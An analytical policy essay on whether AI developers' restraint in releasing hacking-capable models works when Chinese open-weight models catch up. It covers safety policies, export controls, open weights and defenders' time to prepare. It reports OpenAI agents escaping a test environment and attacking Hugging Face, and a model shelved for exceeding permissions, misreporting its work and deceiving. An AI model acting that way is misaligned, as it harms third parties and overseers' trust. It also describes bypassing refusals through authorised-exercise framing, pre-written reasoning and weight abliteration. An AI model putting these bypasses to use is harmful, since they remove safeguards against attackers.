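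Anthropic plans to keep its existing biology safeguards regardless of what rivals release, so a permissive Chinese model would not justify dropping them under the policy. None of the policy's four danger thresholds is specifically about hacking, so Anthropic could change who may use Mythos Preview without violating the policy.

Some of its other promises depend directly on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
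|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that case | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can |
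| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could afford too | To try hard to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" means a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI is roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models, so the first two promises may soon matter if they don't already. With OpenAI so close behind, Anthropic would struggle to show that it has a clear lead. The second promise lapses if even one competitor at that level cannot show its model is safe. It would probably lapse if a developer published the weights of such a model with safeguards anyone could remove. There is no good evidence that GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro is that capable.

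If Anthropic relies heavily on the risks its rivals pose to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must both approve the decision. Anthropic must also publish a comparison with its competitors and say how the comparison affected its judgement. It has kept the option of pausing in situations the table doesn't cover.

OpenAI kept its rule but added an exception, while Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic's change is larger and is the best evidence that competition can loosen a developer's rules. But Anthropic made it almost six months before GLM-5.3, and its argument applies equally to careless American and Chinese companies.

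### When access widened

When OpenAI released a larger GPT-2 in May 2019, one reason it gave was that many others could already train a model that good. No US developer cited other developers so explicitly in 2026, but a Chinese model put pressure on US safeguards that July.

That month, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Hugging Face tried to use leading US models to analyse data from the attack, but the models refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that the company used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. One analyst saw a "competitive opening" for Chinese developers, but wanted US companies to give suitable users more access rather than simply remove the safeguards.

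OpenAI did roughly that and admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted users. OpenAI had good reason to help a company its own models had attacked, so the Chinese competition may have had little effect on its decision.

On 10 August OpenAI also gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders had complained of frequent refusals. OpenAI explained in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that offensive abilities were spreading and defenders had little time left to prepare. The release could not have been a response to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced four days later. Kimi K3 was already out, but it was poor at building exploits. OpenAI later promised defenders $1 billion in subsidised access and training, for much the same reason (OpenAI's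 *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*).

These decisions gave more people access to hacking abilities, but only people OpenAI had checked, so an attacker with an ordinary account gained nothing from them.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic still had not put Mythos Preview on general sale in mid-November, three months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. This is weak evidence that Anthropic kept its restrictions in place, because it had been selling Fable 5, a stronger model with filters, since the summer. But a Chinese release doesn't explain the decision to release Fable 5, because Anthropic first released it in June, when no downloadable model came near Mythos Preview at building exploits.

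### Models held back after GLM-5.3

OpenAI's rules became stricter in the same months. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has worked out suitable safeguards. By 18 August it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

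OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cited progress elsewhere as a reason for more urgency about safety. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes him on the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

On 28 September, about six weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its permissions and telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It was also more prone to deception than earlier models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

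OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company's new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". They include safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month, so the delay was fairly short.

The shelving shows that OpenAI was willing to lose some sales for safety after GLM-5.3 came out. It is much weaker evidence about the clause on other developers, because the problem was the model's own behaviour. A customer whose AI agent exceeds its permissions is no safer because a Chinese model is available for download. GLM-5.3 was also well behind OpenAI's best models, so OpenAI could wait. It would face more pressure to loosen its rules if a downloadable model matched its best one and customers began leaving because of filters against misuse.

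Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than four weeks earlier. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei (2026)), where he also proposes principles for legislation and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic does so only sometimes, and that by racing to build better models it encourages others to race too.

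Some Chinese developers also became more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking skills of its Hy4 model, much as Moonshot had with K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba announced its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights. These changes followed China's draft export controls. Because three companies made similar decisions within weeks, it is more likely that state pressure played a part, and US developers will find it harder to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to China.

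### Attempts at joint restraint

US developers would have less reason to rely on such clauses if their rivals agreed to the same limits. But US antitrust law restricts competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement even if its purpose was safety. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver, and OpenAI has promised to develop voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support".

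On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Executives can express the same opinion in public without having agreed to anything, so the subscribers will need better evidence than those public statements. Even so, the threat of such lawsuits may discourage companies from discussing a pause. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

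A waiver would let companies talk without requiring them to restrain themselves. It could help them agree on limits for American open-weight models, but it would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot.

Talks between governments could in principle cover those companies. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, AI should stay "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no such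 agreement in the written statements. Neither government has announced a joint rule on publishing model weights.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, is more specific. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

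None of the Paris Call's reported terms deals specifically with open-weight models. Outside testing would help with these models if it took place before release, when the developer could still keep the weights private. Incident alerts would help less, because developers can't monitor downloaded copies.

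## The arguments over whether restraint by one side works

Without a joint rule, each developer has to decide alone whether to hold back a dangerous model. Many critics see little point in doing so. Step by step, their case is:

1. Others will match any withheld ability within months.
2. A match without safeguards reaches the same people the developer wanted to stop.
3. Keeping the ability from those people is the only benefit of restraint.
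4. So restraint by one side achieves little.

A delay can be worth having even though it ends, so the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose a model would help criminals do $1 billion of damage a month. Keeping it from them for five months prevents $5 billion of damage, whatever happens in the sixth. The critics therefore also have to assume that attackers would do little extra harm if they had the model during the delay.

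Few people make the argument in exactly this form. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, comes close in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. He accepts that an export control can provide "friction and time" but adds that "friction is not safety".

### Do others always catch up within months?

Other developers largely caught up with Mythos Preview. OpenAI came close within weeks, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test of exploit building within five months.

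The policy researcher Helen Toner gives a general reason to expect this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Anyone trying to keep an ability scarce, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, therefore has to control more people and machines every year.

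Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. Real nuclear weapons still depend on enriched uranium, and the Knight First Amendment Institute thinks this physical bottleneck made limits on their spread at least somewhat enforceable, though the effort also took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

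The best objection is that governments can affect how quickly others catch up. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones and argues that they could not keep up without American chips. If so, tighter controls on those chips would lengthen the lag.

This reply has limits. The same source estimates that the US has roughly 16 times China's computing power. If the computing power used for the best models grows fourfold a year, a developer with a sixteenth as much should be two years behind, but Chinese developers are much closer than that. They may get more out of each chip, copy more, or rent more chips abroad than the estimate allows for, and the American total is divided among several companies. Better controls could still add months to the lag, but these figures give little reason to expect them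 to add years.

Developers outside the US also have to publish the weights of a matching model before everyone can use it. Fedasiuk (2026) expects in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models will not stay freely downloadable, and The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggested in July that limits may now be necessary. Alibaba has since withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. But Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro a month after Fedasiuk wrote, and one such release is enough to give everyone access.

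### The least cautious developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why one release is so likely. It describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and each of them can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on personal judgement, someone will take the step more often than would be best, because only one person has to underestimate the harm. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares it to an auction, in which the winner may well have paid too much because every other bidder valued the item less.

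An illustrative sum shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to build it has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If only one developer can build it, the chance that the model comes out is 20%. If five can, and they judge independently, it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

and if ten can, it is 89%.

Restraint by one developer hardly changes the outcome once several have the same ability. But in early April 2026 Anthropic was the only developer known to have a model like Mythos Preview, so for a few weeks only its decision mattered. More developers could then make the same decision. Restraint by the leading developer therefore delays a release but cannot be expected to prevent one.

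The theory fits published weights better than hosted services, because a developer can withdraw a hosted service, as OpenAI could have done with GPT-5.5 if it had misjudged the danger. The theory also assumes good intentions, but a developer that expects to win customers by publishing its model has an extra reason to play down the harm, so the real odds may be worse than in the theory. But developers also read each other's warnings and can change their minds, as Connor Leahy did over the GPT-2 replication in 2019.

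Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that they themselves admit history does not clearly support the principle. GPT-2 is a small example of the principle's drawbacks. OpenAI's fears about the model proved premature, and if every other developer had deferred to them indefinitely, researchers would have lost a useful and mostly harmless model. Deferring to the most cautious developer makes more sense for abilities that testers have measured than for ones that a developer merely fears.

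### Would a downloadable copy reach the same people?

Trained refusals are unlikely to stop hackers. In June a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's later, detailed tests, GLM-5.3 refused an openly malicious request but complied 64% of the time when the researchers described the same sort of work as an authorised security exercise. It complied 92% of the time when they also wrote the opening of its reasoning.

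Anthropic's researchers then altered the weights to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration. The altered model complied every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while its general scientific ability stayed much the same. Attackers did not need to do this themselves, because several developers had published altered versions within days of the launch.

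However, people who download a model also need computing power and suitable software to use it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks critics of open weights forget this, according to a summary by 4o4 AI. His objection was stronger in the spring than it is now. In July the developer of ARTEX gave away software that lets a model run attacks, and the autumn's attackers found models that were cheap enough. Saxe expected eight Nvidia H200 chips to be enough to run GLM-5.2 privately. The objection still applies to a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs much more expensive hardware.

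Many attackers also don't need the best model. OpenAI acknowledges in its cybersecurity action plan that hackers can do real harm with capable mid-range models, because so much software is old or badly maintained. Most of the attacks that investigators described in the autumn fit this pattern. Neither Anthropic's restriction nor Z.ai's release made much difference to these attackers.

Those most affected are the groups that could carry out advanced attacks only with a model's help. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* predicts that they will include many more governments as well as criminal groups. A government or a well-funded gang can afford the hardware and hire someone to set it up, so the critics are right that, for these groups, publishing an equally capable model undoes the restriction.

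### How much danger one release adds

What matters for any single release is the danger it adds to what people could do already. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this marginal risk and set out six steps for judging it:

1. Name the threat, and who would carry it out with what resources.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
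3. Work out what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They then applied the method to two threats. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, since anyone could adapt a downloaded image model to a particular victim. The marginal risk they found for automated searches for software flaws was low, and they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this.

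The finding on software dates from February 2024 and is out of date. It also depended on stated assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Mythos Preview put the second assumption in doubt. Under the US order of June 2026, the first did not hold for defenders who relied on Mythos 5.

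The method is still useful because it shows why the value of a restriction changes with time. A public release of Mythos Preview without safeguards in early April would have given attackers something they could get nowhere else. By September they could download GLM-5.3, so the same release would have added much less. This supports reviewing a restriction every few months, but not skipping it, since the danger was greatest at the start.

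The method can also mislead if every developer compares its release only with the others' and concludes that its own adds nothing, as some developers already do in biology. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps do not solve coordination problems. The steps also do not weigh the benefits of a release or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Time to prepare

Restraint can give defenders time to prepare, even if attackers later gain the same ability. The weakest part of the case against restraint is the assumption that its only benefit is to deny attackers an ability. Toner calls the period between the first model with a dangerous ability and that ability's wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can fix software, train the staff of power and water companies, build new defensive tools and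 plan how to recover from a major attack.

A longer delay before wide release extends the buffer, and so does an earlier warning, such as from tests showing that an ability is about to appear. Toner therefore supports short delays but opposes trying to stop a model's spread indefinitely, which she thinks would be ineffective and invasive.

How much protection the time buys depends on how fast defenders work. The following figures are illustrative. If defenders fix a share *f* of the remaining flaws each month, then after a lag of *L* months they have fixed

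1 − (1 − *f*)^*L*

of the flaws they started with.

| Lag | 5% fixed a month | 10% fixed a month | 20% fixed a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 19% | 34% | 59% |
| 5 months | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 10 months | 40% | 65% | 89% |

If defenders fix software at 10% a month, a fifth month of lag raises the total fixed from 34% to 41%. Halving their speed has a much bigger effect, lowering the five-month total from 41% to 23%. At 5% a month, they need just over ten months to reach 41%. A government may therefore gain more protection by paying people to fix software than by delaying a rival by a few weeks.

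Maintainers have repaired flaws more slowly than the rate in any column of the table. Krikorian notes that by late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had repaired 97. By early November they had repaired about 12% of those reported. If every report had gone out in April, that would be a little under 2% a month, and five months at 2% would fix about 10%. The true monthly rate is higher, because many of the reports were only weeks old, but it is hard to see how it could have been near 10% a month.

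The percentage of flaws fixed is also only a rough guide to safety. For example, defenders might have fixed 41% of flaws, with each flaw having the same independent chance of repair. If a company's system has three flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, there is then a 93% chance that at least one is still open. But some attacks need several flaws in combination, and the chance that three particular flaws are all still open is only about 21%. Kapoor and colleagues describe layered defences that force attackers to combine flaws in this way, so that partial repairs help a great deal.

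The sum also leaves out the time users take to install an update. If they take a month, repairs made in the last month of the lag come too late, so a five-month lag leaves at most four months for useful repairs.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same thinking to AI in general. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected once an ability has spread to a given extent. It argues that controlling which systems people develop and who gets them becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. It presents adaptation as a complement to such controls.

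Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, that the necessary work may be too difficult, and that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Free software like ARTEX comes fairly close to that. In biology, a few months allow little preparation of any kind.

Restraint can also help if rivals copy it. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights was too short to achieve much, but an observer told Baptista and Chen that it appeared to be the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. It is impossible to know whether Z.ai would have done so without Anthropic's and OpenAI's example.

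### Does restraint make things worse?

Some critics go further and think that restraint does harm. Saxe, a security researcher, wrote in June that attackers could now run GLM-5.2 in secret while defenders had lost Mythos, a constantly monitored model that ran on private servers. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, attributes a similar argument to the security researcher Niels Provos and to Saif Khan of the think tank IFP, a former adviser to the US Commerce Secretary. In this account, restricting American models without a plan for comparable open ones from abroad does not slow the spread of such models. It also leaves China to supply the world's open models and puts US defenders at a disadvantage.

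This is a strong objection to the order of 12 June, which took a model away from people who were already using it to repair software. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, argued for lifting the ban in an interview with Hendrix (2026), and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of practitioners considered the ban misguided. The objection is weaker against Project Glasswing, which gave defenders Mythos Preview when attackers had nothing like it. Glasswing's fault was leaving out most of the organisations that needed help.

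In a concession to the other side, Saxe also writes that before GLM-5.2, attackers who used the best models knew the developer was logging their requests and might later expose their methods and targets. He thinks this put many of them off. If he is right, a monitored service deters attackers even when they can get past its filters, and the most valuable part of restraint is keeping the weights private. Saxe wants US companies to give defenders much wider access to such services, even if some attackers get in as well, but he isn't asking them to publish their weights.

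How many attackers the logs deterred is uncertain, since plenty took the risk anyway, including the one who used Claude against Mexican government agencies.

It is also uncertain whether restrictions send users to models with fewer safeguards. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as a model without borders that any company could download. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both releases came too soon after the order for the models to have been developed in response to it, though the order gave both useful publicity.

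Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic had nearly tripled since January, to almost 60%. Price explains this better than restraint does. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Krikorian said that cheaper models can do routine work for as little as a fiftieth of what the best models cost. Most routine work doesn't need the abilities that US developers restricted. A sudden rise in the use of Chinese models by security companies in particular, in the weeks after 12 June, would be much better evidence that the order drove customers away. In one clear case, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after US models refused to help, but the US models' filters caused the refusal, not the order.

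Another worry is that restrictions fall on the wrong company. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* warned in June that the order could slow down the laboratory most concerned with safety, which employs many foreigners, while its rivals carried on. The order ended too soon to have much of this effect, but a long one might well have had it.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises two objections that would apply even if restraint worked perfectly. Limited access puts control of the technology in the hands of a few companies, and the effort to keep attackers out draws money away from making systems harder to attack. The first problem is real and grows the longer a restriction lasts. The second depends on budgets, because a company can limit access to a model and also pay maintainers to fix software, though the slow repairs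 suggest that nobody has paid for enough of this work.

### Does announcing an ability spur rivals?

A developer that announces it has built something too dangerous to release also tells its rivals that it can be built. OpenAI did this with o1, and Mythos Preview may have had a similar effect. Chinese and Russian organisations were exposed to attacks by such a model but could not use it for defence. Just Security expected this to make catching up more important to Chinese companies, whether by distillation or any other means, and to make China more interested in negotiating.

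The announcement cannot explain the first match, because OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 within weeks, too soon to have trained it in response. The announcement may have influenced GLM-5.3, since Z.ai added training tasks that rewarded the model for finding flaws. If Z.ai's records showed that it added them only after 7 April, Anthropic's publicity would look like part of the reason. But Z.ai was already improving its models' programming, which tends to improve hacking too, so the announcement probably affected the timing more than the result.

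If Anthropic had kept quiet about the ability, banks, hospitals and software maintainers could not have prepared for it. Anthropic could also hardly have sent maintainers thousands of unexplained flaw reports without people guessing the source. A developer can limit how much an announcement helps competitors by saying what a model can do but little about how it was trained. Anthropic attributed the ability to general improvements in programming and reasoning, which competitors were already pursuing, so the explanation gave them no new method.

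### Wider access for defenders

The proposal with the most support is to give defenders better models sooner. OpenAI, Anthropic, Saxe and Krikorian all favour some version of it. They differ over how carefully a company should check its users, and Saxe is the most willing to accept that some attackers will get access.

On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in a post titled *The Defender's Window* that the model seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape" once its weights came out. He urged companies to let AI agents examine their own systems immediately. He had tried this on his personal website with the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. Brockman was also recommending his own company's products, although he told readers to consider competitors'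 as well.

Brockman's post does not propose restricting open weights, though some readers may take it that way. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may have exceeded the threat, and cites Kimi K3's failure to complete any exploits on ExploitBench. Kimi K3's result is a poor guide to GLM-5.3, which completed 50 exploits in Anthropic's test.

### For and against open weights

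Support for limits came mainly from Washington. In July, US officials were considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A ban would protect US developers from cheaper competition but would do little about hackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in a statement that people who misuse such models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good.

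Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a middle course that would require every model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before its developer can sell it in the US. Developers that want American customers would then have a reason to make their models safer, though those that give their weights away and earn their money elsewhere would have much less reason to do so.

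On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicised an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The 25 companies and organisations that signed it, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Mozilla, accept that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find faults in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later signed too.

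Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and other companies build products on them. But four of the original signatories (Nvidia, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation) were also founding partners of Project Glasswing. A company can support open weights in general and still think that one unusually dangerous model should stay restricted for a while. The signatories don't say in the letter how dangerous a model would have to be for them to support restricting it.

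Amodei agreed with much of the letter but thought its signatories were too confident that openness favours defenders. He thought wide access was at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, and wanted each model tested to settle the question. The signatories also defend distillation as a normal technique, which surprised Willison. They want laws aimed at unlawful copying, which Amodei read as the same remedy he favours.

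Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Rogin and Frankel that the US should compete by publishing better open models. Just Security has published a related argument that shutting down American open-weight development would send the world's users to Chinese models without slowing China. That is plausible for ordinary work, but an American model with Mythos Preview's abilities and public weights would be as hard to control as a Chinese one.

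### Tighter export controls

Amodei wants the US to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to act against smuggling and to stop large-scale distillation. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the US has and use it for war or repression, so he cares little whether its models are open. Slowing the training of models beyond the reach of US law would also help against misuse, but he treats this as secondary.

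Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Toner's distinction helps identify them. Chip controls can limit who trains the best models, because that takes an enormous number of chips, but they cannot stop someone with eight chips in a basement from running a model that is already public.

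Supporters of these controls often add that a bigger lead would let the US slow down safely. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, but they seemed to want as large a lead as possible. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent reason not to regulate the speed of development. Politicians could address this by setting a target in advance, such as nine months, and committing to what they would do on reaching it.

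### International agreement

Most AI policy assumes that a few companies control the dangerous models and that governments can make demands of those companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes in *Import AI 465* that this assumption fails once a powerful model's weights are public. He also describes a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a US standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testing could become compulsory once the method was shown to work, and other countries could build on it.

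Amodei also wants compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, and says it would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible, because it is also in China's interest. The same reasoning could apply to hacking by criminals, since anyone can use a published model to attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones. American and Chinese participants in a dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University have examined whether their governments could coordinate against misuse by such groups.

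Cooperation on state hacking would be much harder, because both governments do it themselves. An agreement on model weights would also have to cover every developer able to build a dangerous model, and give each a reason to wait when a test goes badly.
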